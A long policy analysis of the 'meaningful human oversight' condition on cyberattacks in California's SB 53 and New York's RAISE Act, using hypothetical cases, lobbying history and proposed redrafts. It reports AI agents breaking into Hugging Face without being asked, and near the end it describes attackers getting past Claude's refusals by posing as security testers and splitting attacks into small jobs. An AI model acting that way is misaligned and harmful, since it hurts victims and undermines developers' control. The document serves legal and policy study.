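The narrow reading is right that any one of oversight, intervention and supervision, if meaningful, keeps an attack from meeting the condition. The broad reading would be much easier to defend if an attack met the condition whenever one of the three was missing, but then an attack that a hacker watched from start to finish would count if the hacker never needed to interrupt it. Even case 2 could count if all of the agent's proposals happened to be good, so a well-managed attack would be more likely to count than a badly managed one. The broad reading therefore has to rely on the word "meaningful" instead of "or".

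Legal summaries of the clause tend to hide the issue by using only one of its three nouns. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) shortens them to "without meaningful human oversight", while Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* refer to "meaningful human intervention". The choice of noun can change the result, since a hacker who watches the whole attack without acting has overseen it but has not intervened.

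Statutes often use several near-synonyms for one idea, so a court could decide that all three nouns together mean effective human control. This would help the broad reading slightly, because a single intervention would no longer be enough to decide the question.

It is harder to decide whether a power to intervene counts as oversight when nobody uses it. In case 4, the person could come back and shut the agent down. The developer might be able to suspend the account, and in case 5 the business could switch off its own agent. If an unused power counted, almost no attack would meet the condition, because somebody can nearly always shut the model down. The few attacks that did would mostly be by models that had escaped everyone's control, which the definition already covers in a separate item.

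So the power to stop an attack is not enough if the person isn't paying attention to it. A lifeguard who sleeps through a shift has not supervised the swimmers, even though he could have dived in at any time. "Intervention" requires an act, but oversight and supervision require only that someone follow events and be ready to act, like a lifeguard who watches the pool all day and never enters the water. A hacker who reads an agent's hourly reports and sees no reason to interfere may well count as overseeing the attack. But the hacker must also be able to react in time, and hourly reports give no real chance to stop an agent that can erase a company's data in four minutes.

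A developer's software for detecting misuse does not count as oversight under the condition, however good it is, because the oversight has to be human. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of New York's amendment, defines "person" to include companies but uses "human" in the oversight condition. An employee who receives the software's alerts and acts on them could provide some human oversight.

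### Whose oversight counts

The law's reach depends partly on the quality of the oversight, but even more on whether oversight by the attacker counts.

If an attacker's control counts as oversight, an attack falls outside the condition when the criminal manages the agent closely. That would exclude most malicious use, assuming attackers usually monitor their attacks. If only oversight meant to prevent harm counts, almost every attack that a model carries out for a hacker would meet the condition, including case 2, because hackers do not supervise their agents to protect the victims.

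The text gives this protective view some support. The duty to manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" plainly uses "oversight" to mean a restraint that exists for safety, and courts usually presume that a word keeps the same meaning throughout a statute. The Assembly committee also treated oversight as protective when it described malfunctioning models that act "without the direct control of a human overseer".

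The committee's account of the risks also supports the protective view. The committee listed cyberattacks under malicious use, separately from malfunctions, and expected developers to explain whether their catastrophic risks came from "misuse or model evasion". A definition that excluded most malicious cyberattacks would fit poorly with that account but would not contradict it, because the weapons item still covers misuse.

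The main objection to the protective view is that the condition would then exclude almost nothing. It might exclude some supervised accidents, such as when a security engineer watches an agent test a client's network with permission and fails to stop it from spreading into a neighbouring company's systems. Legislators may have wanted to exclude such cases, but they also attached the condition to murder, assault, extortion and theft, and a murder would rarely happen under the supervision of someone trying to prevent harm. Earlier drafts of SB 53 had no such condition on cyberattacks, and it is hard to see why legislators would have added one that changed so little.

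The separate item on a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" gives another reason for doubt, because it does not require the user to be honest. A hacker who runs a model and a thief who copies one and runs it on a private server are both users in the ordinary sense. If the thief's agent broke free and attacked targets of its own choosing, it would be evading its user's control. The drafters were apparently willing to count a criminal's control of a model, which makes it harder to argue that a criminal's oversight can never qualify.

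The same wording defeats a compromise that would read "human" as only the developer's staff or the model's user. The user may be the hacker, whose control would then still count as human oversight.

The item on evading control requires the model to do the evading, so it does not cover typical jailbreaking, in which a user gets around the developer's safeguards by disguising requests. Hackers often do this, and a jailbroken model is in some sense outside its developer's control. But if jailbreaking were enough, most hacking with a well-guarded model would count under this item, and the oversight condition would again have little purpose.

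Counting every human's oversight also has an odd consequence. Suppose an employee of the developer notices an attack in progress, watches it for a day and decides not to suspend the account. Someone with the power to stop the attack has overseen it, so the developer's own failure could take the attack outside the definition. A court would probably try to avoid this result, perhaps by deciding that such poor oversight was not meaningful. The protective view has the same problem, because the employee's job was to prevent harm.

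The broad reading is more convincing if an attacker's oversight can count, as long as it is real. "Human" then keeps its ordinary meaning, and the condition still excludes some attacks. But the definition would not cover attackers who manage their agents carefully, and they may be among the most dangerous.

### The broad reading and the five cases

The table applies this version of the broad reading to the five cases, alongside the protective view.

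| Case | Broad reading | If only protective oversight counts | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model writes code and the hacker runs it | Not covered | Not covered | Very little |
| 2. The hacker reads and approves every step | Does not meet the condition | Meets it | Whether the hacker understands the proposals |
| 3. The hacker approves a few stages | Depends on the quality of the approvals | Meets it | How much of the attack the approvals must cover |
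| 4. A person names the target and leaves | Meets it | Meets it | Whether detailed advance instructions would change the result |
| 5. A business gives the agent a lawful task | Meets it | Meets it | Whether anyone at the business was following the agent's work |

Case 1 is excluded on this reading, as on the narrow one, because the model's help is not an attack by the model, however "meaningful" is interpreted.

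In case 2 the hacker reads every proposal but might not understand it. A novice might approve a change to a server's permissions without knowing what it would do. That novice would fail California's privacy test, which requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the computer's output. A court could conclude that the attack had no meaningful oversight, but that is about as far as the broad reading can go, since the novice still decides whether each step happens.

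As on the narrow reading, case 5 meets the condition unless somebody at the business followed what the agent was doing. An employee who saw only a "task in progress" screen would not have overseen the attack. The answer is less clear if an employee watched the commands scroll past but did not recognize them as an attack. On the broad reading, that is probably not meaningful oversight either, because the employee had no basis for stopping anything.

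As described, Case 4 also meets the condition, but different instructions could make that doubtful. A hacker might write forty pages of instructions on which systems to attack first, what to destroy and when to stop, and leave the agent to follow them. The hacker would then have made most of the important decisions. People don't normally call this supervision, just as they don't say that the author of a recipe supervises the cook, but a court might accept such tight control in advance as a form of oversight. The court would have much less reason to accept an order to do as much damage as possible as oversight.

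The narrow and broad readings differ most over case 3. If the hacker glances at a summary for ten seconds before letting the agent erase the company's data, the attack counts under the broad reading but probably not under the narrow one, because the hacker chose the victim and controlled the timing. If the hacker studies what the agent has found and changes the plan, the attack counts under neither reading.

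Many real attacks would fall between those two, and the result would depend on which "conduct" the person has to oversee. If it is the whole attack, three well-judged decisions could be enough, just as a general can oversee a battle without approving each shot. But suppose the agent spends eight hours between approvals erasing data, at three commands a second. Nobody would see those 86,400 commands, and the erasure could itself be a cyberattack. Neither statute has a rule for dividing an attack into parts. The requirement that the damage arise from "a single incident" might lead a court to look at the whole attack, but one incident can include more than one piece of conduct.

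## The case for limiting the definition to autonomous attacks

None of the trade groups, officials or analysts who favour a narrow law appears to have publicly defended the oversight condition by name. Their arguments mostly concern narrow regulation in general, or the earlier wording on cyberattacks. A defence of the condition itself therefore has to combine those arguments with others that nobody seems to have made during the debate.

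### What the industry groups asked for

The most specific objection dates from July 2025, when SB 53 still covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups objected that existing software could already "assist in a cyberattack". They compared the danger to that of the internet and ordinary computers, which criminals already use for ransomware, and argued that the bill should address only risks that were new with advanced AI.

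The groups also listed things that a more focused safety protocol would leave out. SB 53 now has exclusions resembling three of them: publicly available data, "nonmaterial contribution" and "federation operation" (probably a slip for federal operations). The list also included blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats. Legislators kept all three in the definition, but only where the model acts with no meaningful human oversight.

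No known document shows that this letter led to the amendments, and other lobbyists may have asked for the same changes. But the resemblance suggests that the oversight condition could have been a compromise between removing cyberattacks from the bill and covering any model that helped with one.

The Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected to the same word in an August 21 letter, calling the focus on a model's ability to "assist in" a cyberattack overly broad. It also said the bill's definitions gave developers no measurable threshold. Legislators removed "assist" about two weeks later. But neither this letter nor the July one proposed a test based on human oversight. The July letter even criticized the item on crimes, which already applied only to conduct with "limited human intervention".

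The groups said less at the hearings. In July, the Chamber's witness asked for definitions that were "simplified and narrowed", according to CalMatters. A witness for TechNet, another trade group, wanted the bill to focus on the "capabilities and risk of the model itself". That argument gives little support to the oversight condition, because a model's ability to help a hacker doesn't depend on how closely the hacker supervises it. The Computer and Communications Industry Association endorsed both groups' comments. Chamber of Progress said it loved the bill's plan for a public computing cluster and opposed the rest. The oversight condition was in the bill by the September hearing, but all four groups only referred to their letters or to one another's comments, according to the CalMatters transcript.

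### Computer-crime law already covers the hacker

Opponents of AI safety bills often say that the law should focus on people who misuse models. CalChamber (2024), the Chamber's news service, objected that SB 1047 would make developers liable for failing to block "any conceivably harmful use of their models by others". When Governor Newsom vetoed that bill, he wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". Their comments support leaving human-directed attacks to the criminal law, though neither was discussing the oversight condition.

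That law is broad. California Penal Code section 502 makes it a crime to knowingly enter a computer system without permission and copy, alter or destroy its data. It also covers anyone who knowingly helps provide a means of illegal access. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly send a program or command and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer, which includes almost any machine connected to the internet. Both statutes also let some victims sue.

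Neither statute requires the hacker to type the commands personally. The people behind cases 1 to 4 would all be guilty of serious crimes, whether they ran the code themselves or told an agent what to attack. On this argument, a second law about the same attacks would add paperwork for developers without increasing the hackers' criminal liability.

The best reply is that computer-crime law punishes attackers after the fact, while SB 53 is meant to make developers examine a model's dangers before they release it. Punishment also requires the police to identify and arrest the attacker, which is often impossible when the attacker is abroad. Senator Wiener, who wrote the bill, made a similar point in September when a legislator asked whether "nefarious" people would care about following the law. According to CalMatters, he answered that developers can design models to "reduce the ability of people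 to use them for terrible purposes".

Computer-crime law gives developers little reason to do that. Section 502 covers only people who knowingly help a hacker, and a company selling a general-purpose model normally doesn't. The federal act expressly bars civil suits brought under it for negligent software design. The Chamber's complaint about liability has less force against SB 53 than it had against SB 1047. According to CalMatters, Wiener told the July hearing that SB 53 created "no new liability for harms" and that its purpose was transparency.

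### Attacks that nobody ordered

Computer-crime law is weakest when no person intended the attack. In case 5, the business wanted to know why its customers' payments were failing, and nobody there knowingly broke into the payments company. A prosecutor can't charge the model. The payments company could sue the business for negligence, but it would have to show that a careful business would have foreseen and prevented the attack. A defender of the oversight condition could say that developers' duties matter most in these cases, because no criminal law deters anyone from causing such attacks.

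This may be the best argument for the condition, although nobody seems to have made it during the debate over SB 53. But the condition doesn't match the gap in the criminal law. In case 4, the person who orders the damage and walks away is plainly guilty under both computer-crime statutes, yet the attack probably meets the oversight condition on either reading. If an employee in case 5 had monitored the agent's commands, the incident might have fallen outside the condition, even though a prosecutor would still have struggled to prove a crime.

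The mismatch arises because criminal liability depends on what a person knew and intended, while the condition depends on whether anyone was overseeing the model. Legislators who wanted to fill the gap could have covered attacks that no person intended. The argument is stronger under the widest version of the narrow reading, which excludes case 4 but fits the statute's words poorly.

Those words fit better with the argument that an unsupervised attack may be harder to stop, because there is nobody to arrest, bargain with or frighten into calling it off. A ransomware gang usually wants to be paid and may limit the damage to keep its victim in business, whereas an unsupervised agent might keep spreading after the damage has stopped serving any purpose. But supervision can also make an attack worse, because a skilled hacker can correct an agent's mistakes and steer it toward the systems the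 victim most needs. It isn't clear which effect is larger, and the answer probably varies with the attacker.

### Code that helps attackers and defenders

Security work requires many of the same skills as hacking. To fix a flaw in a program, an engineer has to find it and often show that someone could exploit it. A model that can do this for the program's owner can also do it for an attacker, and the two requests may look identical. The Assembly committee's background paper for an August 2026 hearing reflects this overlap when it describes frontier AI as "redefining offensive and defensive cybersecurity capabilities".

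The trade groups' objection to "assist" follows from this. If a law treats help with a cyberattack as a danger sign, a developer might make its model worse at security work to report a lower risk. Defenders would lose a useful tool, while attackers could switch to models from developers the law doesn't cover. CalChamber argued similarly against SB 1047, saying the bill would hold back AI that could protect businesses from dangerous models built elsewhere.

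The objection was strong against the July 2025 draft, which defined a "dangerous capability" without any minimum amount of harm. Almost any model that writes code could arguably "assist in a cyberattack". Amendments agreed that month would also have required a developer to tell the state when a model first reached the company's own threshold for such a capability. The trade groups acknowledged that, apart from this requirement, dangerous capabilities were relevant only "to the extent they create catastrophic risk".

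The argument is weaker when applied to the law as enacted. In September, legislators removed the separate definition of dangerous capabilities and the report that went with it. Even if they had kept "assist", a model's help would have counted only if it could foreseeably and materially contribute to harm above the law's thresholds in a single incident. An ordinary programming tool is not a frontier model, and the law excludes information that people can get from other sources. These limits achieve much of what the trade groups wanted.

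Developers have also found ways to measure dangerous help. The Assembly committee quoted a threshold that Google used for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which a model meets if it can "significantly assist" with high-impact cyberattacks and cut their overall cost by a factor of ten or more. A spelling checker for code would not meet it. Applying the threshold involves some guesswork, since nobody knows exactly what an attack would have cost without the model, but it shows that a test for assistance needn't cover every useful tool.

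### The value of a short list

SB 53 works mainly by requiring companies to produce documents and reports, so a longer list of risks means more of both. The Business Software Alliance warned that vague definitions would lead to "over-notification", in which companies report unimportant events. Officials with limited time might then miss the serious ones. In the July letter, trade groups likewise argued that a focused safety protocol would be more effective.

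Some supporters of SB 53 also valued precision. Encode's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025) praised the bill's "tightly defined set of critical safety incidents". In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. These are arguments for a light or well-defined law, but such a law could still cover attacks that people direct.

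California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, has come closest to officially defending narrow reporting. After OpenAI disclosed in summer 2026 that its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, the office said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require a report of "every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company.

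That is a reasonable account of the law, but it doesn't explain the oversight condition. The spokesperson did not mention human oversight, and the $1 billion threshold alone would exclude nearly all incidents even if the law covered human-directed attacks. In July 2025, when the bill still covered models that merely assisted, the Assembly committee said the bill's high threshold meant "only the most dire situations are captured". Few attacks would therefore have been reportable even before legislators added the condition.

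A spokesperson for Governor Newsom gave a more general defence, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the law's yearly review doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so SB 53 doesn't require anyone to check whether the oversight condition still makes sense.

A short list also has a drawback in a law that is supposed to collect evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to learn about AI risks before writing stronger policy, and says California will need to make sure companies report enough information about serious incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warns that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney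 general's suspicions. Each kind of attack the definition leaves out makes the state more dependent on those sources.

The oversight condition may not make the list easier to use. A developer can often see what a customer asked a model to do, but it can't easily tell whether the customer was reading the results. The developer may need information that only the attacker has to decide whether an attack counts. The word "assist" was broad, but a developer could at least look for evidence of assistance in its own records.

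### Why weapons might deserve different treatment

SB 53 covers a model that gives a person expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon, however closely that person supervises it. A defender of the oversight condition has to explain why help with a cyberattack is different. One possible reason is that a disease can spread far beyond its first victims and the deaths it causes are permanent, whereas companies can often rebuild their systems after even a very expensive attack.

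Expertise in making biological weapons may also be scarcer than expertise in hacking, so an AI model that supplied it could make a bigger difference. Criminals can already buy hacking tools and hire people to use them. The Assembly committee described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The chatbots also gave them detailed instructions for making the pathogens. The exercise supports concern about access to knowledge, although following such instructions in a laboratory is much harder than obtaining them.

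Not everyone in the industry accepted that weapons were a special case. Chamber of Progress and its allies described mass-casualty weapons harms as "theoretical" in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, a press release about SB 1047. The committee's staff didn't separate weapons from cyberattacks in this way either. They wrote that every item in SB 53's definition involved something that once "would have required expert-level knowledge", and gave large cyberattacks as an example.

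The argument from harm is also weaker once the law's thresholds apply. A cyberattack that shuts down hospitals and kills 60 people is as deadly as a chemical attack that kills 60, and SB 53 does not cover smaller attacks of either kind. The argument from expertise is better, but it supports a demanding test of the model's help more than a test of whether the hacker supervised the model. The weapons item already requires "expert-level assistance", and legislators could have applied the same requirement to cyberattacks.

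## The case for covering AI-assisted attacks, and ways to redraft the clause

Critics of SB 53 have mostly written about its lack of audits and enforcement, and none appears to have attacked the oversight condition directly. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, came close. It noted that several companies had found people using their models for offensive cyberattacks in 2025, then summarized the definition as covering "autonomous criminal activity such as cyberattacks" without pointing out that this might leave out the attacks it had just mentioned. A case against the condition therefore has to rest mostly on inferences from the statute, starting with the legislature's reasons for passing it.

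### The danger that legislators described

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, includes findings that express concern about AI-enabled hacking without limiting it to autonomous attacks. Hacking with a model's help is AI-enabled whether or not the person watches the model work. This matters more for judging the clause as policy than for interpreting it in court. Legislators expressed concern about misuse, but on the narrow reading, the item on cyberattacks leaves most misuse out.

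The findings also cite the expert report on frontier AI that Governor Newsom commissioned. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes a passage from that report about growing evidence on weapons and loss of control. SB 53 covers both risks in separate items, so the passage doesn't show how the law should treat hacking.

Another finding describes incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's "post-deployment impacts". Once a developer has released a model, customers decide most of what it does. If the definition excludes an attack because a customer directed it, the state loses information about one of those impacts.

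### The same loss with or without a supervisor

The payments company loses $1.2 billion in each of the five cases, whether or not the hacker read the agent's proposals. A defender of the condition could answer that the law often treats equal harms differently, as it does with murder and manslaughter. But murder and manslaughter differ in how blameworthy the killer is, whereas SB 53 is about what developers know and plan for, so a hacker's supervision of the agent should matter only if it changes the danger or the developer's ability to reduce it.

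A developer can probably use much the same measures against the hacker in case 2 as against the one in case 4. It can train a model to refuse certain requests, watch accounts for signs of hacking, and restrict access to its most capable models.

Human supervision can often make an attack more dangerous, since a hacker can leave an AI agent alone while it is doing well and help only when it gets stuck. A developer that studies only unsupervised attacks might therefore underestimate the worst that people could do with its model.

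This argument loses some of its force as models improve. If a model could carry out a billion-dollar attack alone, its developer already has to assess that risk, even if every hacker who uses the model supervises it closely. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a safety threshold for autonomous, sophisticated cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). For a model like that, the condition may make little difference to the risk assessment, though it could still affect whether a particular attack counts. The condition leaves the widest gap for models that make hackers much more dangerous but can't finish an attack without them.

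### What a developer can see

The condition is hard to apply because a developer can rarely tell whether a customer was supervising an agent. The logs can be identical whether the customer read every line or none, and a script that types "continue" every few minutes looks much like a person doing the same.

SB 53 addresses this kind of problem elsewhere. According to AGORA's copy of the law, when the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions of covered models and developers, it must consider whether people can tell in advance if a definition applies to them and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The oversight condition would do badly on both criteria, because nobody knows before a model's release how closely its users will supervise it, and after an attack only the hacker may know.

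A defender of the clause could reply that assessing a catastrophic risk means making a forecast, so a developer only has to ask whether someone might foreseeably leave the model to attack unsupervised. It doesn't need to know anything about a particular customer. That is a good answer for risk assessments, but it doesn't help a developer that has just learned of a real attack and has to decide whether the attack meets the definition.

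### Approval in name only

Hackers have no reason to fake oversight, but developers decide how often their agents pause for approval. If an agent asks for confirmation before every major step, nearly every attack with it would involve a person clicking "yes". The developer could then argue that the attacks had human oversight, even if the clicks changed nothing. There is no evidence that any developer has designed a product for this reason, and pausing for confirmation can be a sensible safety feature. It would still be odd if a feature that failed to stop an attack also took the attack outside the law's definition.

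Most of this problem disappears on the broad reading, because approval without review isn't meaningful oversight. The risk of token approval is therefore a better reason to define "meaningful" than to remove the condition.

The amended RAISE Act also preserves a large developer's right to assert that another person or factor was responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk, according to the New York State Senate's text. Even if an attack counted under the definition, the developer could still argue that the hacker was to blame.

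### What wider coverage would mean for defenders

The trade groups' dual-use objection was that a law covering help with cyberattacks would push developers to weaken tools that security engineers need. SB 53 weakens this objection because it requires little of developers after they report a risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that a company can identify a substantial catastrophic risk and have no duty under the law to reduce it. A developer could report that its model helps hackers, explain why defenders need the same abilities, and release the model anyway.

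A cautious company might still restrict a useful tool, because large developers must follow their own published frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, and few companies want to announce that their product is useful for crime. The objection is also stronger against some wordings than others. A clause about what a model itself does on someone's network would hardly affect a tool that finds flaws and explains them to an engineer.

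### Six ways to rewrite the clause

Legislators could widen the clause in at least six ways. One would restore SB 53's wording from July 2025, and another resembles a proposal in Congress. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte and others introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the item on weapons and keeps an oversight condition for cyberattacks.

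The table applies each wording to the five cases, using the same assumptions about damage, foreseeability and contribution as before. "Yes" means the attack would count toward catastrophic risk. The results are inferences from the wording, since no court has considered any of these versions.

| Wording | Case 1: hacker runs the model's code | Case 2: hacker approves every step | Case 3: hacker approves a few stages | Case 4: person names the target and leaves | Case 5: lawful task goes wrong |
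|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current clause, narrow reading | No | No | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| Current clause, broad reading | No | No | Depends on the quality of the approvals | Yes | Yes |
| Delete the condition for cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restore "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replace "no meaningful" with "limited" | No | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
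| Add expert-level assistance | Probably | If the help is expert-level | If the help is expert-level | Yes | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | If the code is a "cyber weapon" | If the agent makes or releases a "cyber weapon" | If the agent makes or releases a "cyber weapon" | Probably | Yes |
| Define oversight so that only lawful users can supply it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Define oversight by attention and understanding | No | No, if the hacker understands the steps | Depends on the quality of the approvals | Yes | Yes |

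**Deleting the condition** for cyberattacks would extend the clause to cases 2 and 3. Legislators would have to move the words about oversight rather than strike them, because those words also limit the item's list of crimes. If legislators struck them, a billion-dollar fraud could count because a model had sent the deceptive emails, even if a swindler closely supervised it.

Even if legislators carefully deleted the oversight condition, the clause would cover some events they might prefer to leave out, such as a security engineer's supervised test that accidentally spreads to another company. An operation by an allied government could count too, because the definition excludes only lawful activity of the US federal government.

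**Restoring "assist"** is the only one of these changes that would plainly cover all five cases, but the dual-use objection also applies most strongly to it. Suppose a model corrects the grammar of a deceptive email, and a gang later uses the email to get into a bank's systems. The email was essential to the attack, but any fluent writer could have corrected it. Lawyers could argue at length over whether the developer's release of the model "materially" contributed to the loss. The $1 billion threshold would keep such disputes rare, but they would be just as hard to resolve.

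**Changing "no meaningful" to "limited"** would mainly add case 3. Someone could argue that an attack with no oversight at all doesn't have "limited" oversight, but "no more than limited" would avoid that problem. This version would cover few events by mistake. It would still exclude attacks that a hacker manages closely, and a developer still couldn't see how closely a hacker was watching.

**Covering expert-level assistance**, as the weapons item does, would exclude the corrected email, since fixing grammar takes no expertise in hacking. Legislators would have to add this wording to the present clause rather than replace the clause, because in case 5 the agent isn't assisting anyone with an attack. The test would cover some honest work, since a model might help an engineer prove that a flaw is dangerous, and a thief might then steal the proof and use it. It would also miss attacks in which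 AI contributes scale more than skill, such as a thousand agents each doing work that an average hacker could do. A test based on how much a model cuts the cost of an attack, like the one Google used for Gemini 2.5 Pro, would handle those attacks better.

The congressional version depends on whether the help was publicly available, not whether it was expert-level. That suits case 1, where the hacker couldn't have found the code elsewhere. But the bill's definitions don't include "cyber weapon". An agent that writes a new program to exploit a flaw has arguably made one, while an agent that logs in with stolen passwords and deletes files using the victim's own software probably hasn't, even if the damage is the same. The bill also drops "supervision" from the oversight condition, leaving "oversight or intervention", which may change little because "supervision" and "oversight" overlap so much.

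**Defining oversight** could produce very different laws. One version might require that "a person using the model lawfully follows its actions, understands them, and can stop them in time". A criminal's control would then never count, so cases 2 and 3 would meet the condition, while the engineer's supervised test might not. Because the condition also governs the listed crimes, this definition would also cover large frauds and extortion schemes that criminals supervise. A version without the word "lawfully" would accept anyone's oversight. It would settle some arguments about careless approval in case 3, but make the result depend even more on the hacker's state of mind, which the developer can't observe.

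Deleting the condition for cyberattacks looks like the best of these changes if the aim is to cover hacking that people direct and AI largely carries out. A developer could often tell from its own logs whether the new wording applied, and the change would not affect tools that only write or explain code. Legislators who also want to cover case 1 would do better to add expert-level assistance than to restore the word "assist".

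A developer can now use one assessment for both states, but would lose that advantage if only one state changed the clause. California would also have to amend the copy of the clause in its Labor Code, or the act's protections for employees would use a different definition from the rest of the act.

### What OpenAI and Senator Wiener have proposed

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on August 21, 2026, its global affairs team asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company as the first major AI lab to call for changes. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.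 It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

The request doesn't mention the oversight condition. OpenAI's description of an incident has no test of human involvement and no minimum amount of damage, so it is broader than the current definition in those respects. But it applies to models a developer is still building or testing. In all five cases the model is already on the market, so the proposal wouldn't change any of the results.

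Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could form a "moat" protecting established companies from smaller rivals. A year earlier, OpenAI itself had told Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs more easily than new ones. In a later policy post, OpenAI wrote that it had already expanded its monitoring during training and evaluations that involve tools. The rule might therefore cost it less than its competitors. But Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary, and a company's self-interest doesn't show that its proposal is wrong.

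Senator Wiener has argued that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have worked better. He told Mission Local that it would have covered the breach of Hugging Face because it had "multiple state pathways" that could have applied. Nathan Calvin of Encode made a related argument about the mandatory audits and preventive duties that the state could have begun to develop. Neither was discussing the oversight condition. The breach is also a poor test of whether the law should cover human-directed hacking, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. SB 1047 would have done more to cover such hacking, since its cyberattack item had no oversight condition, but that item was limited to critical infrastructure.

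### The December 2026 bills

California's new legislative session opened on December 7, 2026, with several AI bills. Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act is mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which companies use AI to build more capable AI. It would require frontier developers to publish monthly reports on their use of computing power, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). The Office of Emergency Services could limit research or delay internal use of new models if progress threatened security or developers' control. The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would also limit the share of computing power the five fastest-moving labs could use for self-improvement. Attorney General Rob Bonta supports the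 bill.

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced two more measures, one to temporarily pause work on self-improving AI and another to require continuous human oversight of AI development by outside evaluators. AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report on a bill that would also let the state halt training in an emergency. The descriptions overlap enough that the Assure Act may be McNerney's oversight measure.

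None of these accounts mentions a change to the definition of catastrophic risk or to the oversight condition. The press could miss a small amendment, as it missed the one in September 2025, but the bills' stated aims concern how companies develop AI rather than how customers use it. If McNerney's oversight measure defined "human oversight", a lawyer could cite that definition in an argument about SB 53, although inspecting an AI company is very different from supervising a cyberattack.

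### Who can change or interpret the clause

Changing the clause in California requires an act of the legislature. The Department of Technology's yearly review doesn't cover it, and the department can only make recommendations. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General revise the definitions of models and developers by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but not the definition of catastrophic risk.

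California's Office of Emergency Services may approve a federal incident-reporting standard that is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and developers can then choose to follow that standard instead. A future federal standard that included human-directed attacks might qualify, but it would bind only the developers that chose it, and California's definition would stay the same.

Congress could go further by overriding state law. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so the phrase "cyber weapon" could matter more than any change California makes to its own clause.

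Courts can interpret the clause only when someone brings a suitable case, and only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties. Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach on November 16, 2026, but Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public-nuisance provisions, and doesn't mention SB 53. A judge could decide those claims without interpreting "meaningful human oversight."

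An employee might be the first to raise the issue in court. SB 53 protects staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious public danger from a catastrophic risk, and it lets them sue a developer that retaliates. If a company dismissed such an employee for warning that hackers could use its model in attacks they supervised themselves, it could argue that this danger wasn't a catastrophic risk. But the employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the report discloses such a danger, so the court might rule for the employee without deciding whether the definition covers supervised attacks.

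New York's new office has more room to act because it can make rules. It couldn't use a rule to delete the condition, since an agency can't repeal part of a statute. But under the New York State Senate's text, the office may recommend changes to any part of the article, including the definition of catastrophic risk, in its annual reports, which start in 2028.

The office may also "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that promote safety and transparency. The law firm Morrison Foerster reads this as a power to impose them, although "consider" is weaker than "impose". If the firm is right, New York could require developers to report large human-directed attacks even though they fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. The rule could apply to any frontier model that operates even partly in the state.

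## How much people did in documented AI-assisted campaigns

In the best-documented hacking campaigns that used AI agents, people usually set the aim and made a few important decisions, while the model did most of the other work. Several resemble case 3, where a hacker approves only a few stages and the narrow and broad readings differ most. The campaigns are test cases only for the oversight condition, not for the whole definition of catastrophic risk, because investigators reported no deaths and no losses close to $1 billion.

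### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known example. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected a spying operation and attributed it to a Chinese state-backed group it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

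The attackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write programs and run commands. They built software around it that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. Claude is trained to refuse to help with attacks, so the attackers claimed to work for security firms and to be testing defences.

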